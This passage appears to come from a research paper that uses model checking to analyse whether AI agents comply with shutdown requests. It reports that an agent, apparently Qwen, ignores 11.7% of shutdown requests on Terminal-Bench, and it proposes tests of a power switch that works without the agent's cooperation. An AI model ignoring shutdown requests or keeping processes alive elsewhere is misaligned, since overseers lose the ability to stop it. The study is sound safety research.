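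Without Stray, AG EF off is true of this model and AG (asked → AF off) is false, whether the agent ignores one request in a thousand or nine in ten. The measured rates are therefore most useful in a probabilistic model, as the probability of the step from Asked back to Linked. A second request would reduce Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench from 11.7% to about 1.4% if its failures were independent, but they probably aren't, because whatever led Qwen to ignore the first request is likely to still be in its context when the second arrives.

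The results give no evidence about the other steps, such as a lost connection coming back, or about a power switch that works without the agent's cooperation. Somebody has to test the switch separately, and cutting recordings at many different points would be a good way to choose the situations. A tester could restore a working agent, with its files and running programs, to each point, then cut the power and look for anything still running elsewhere. Each success would be evidence that the real system has the step to Stopped from that situation, as a must-step in the model requires.
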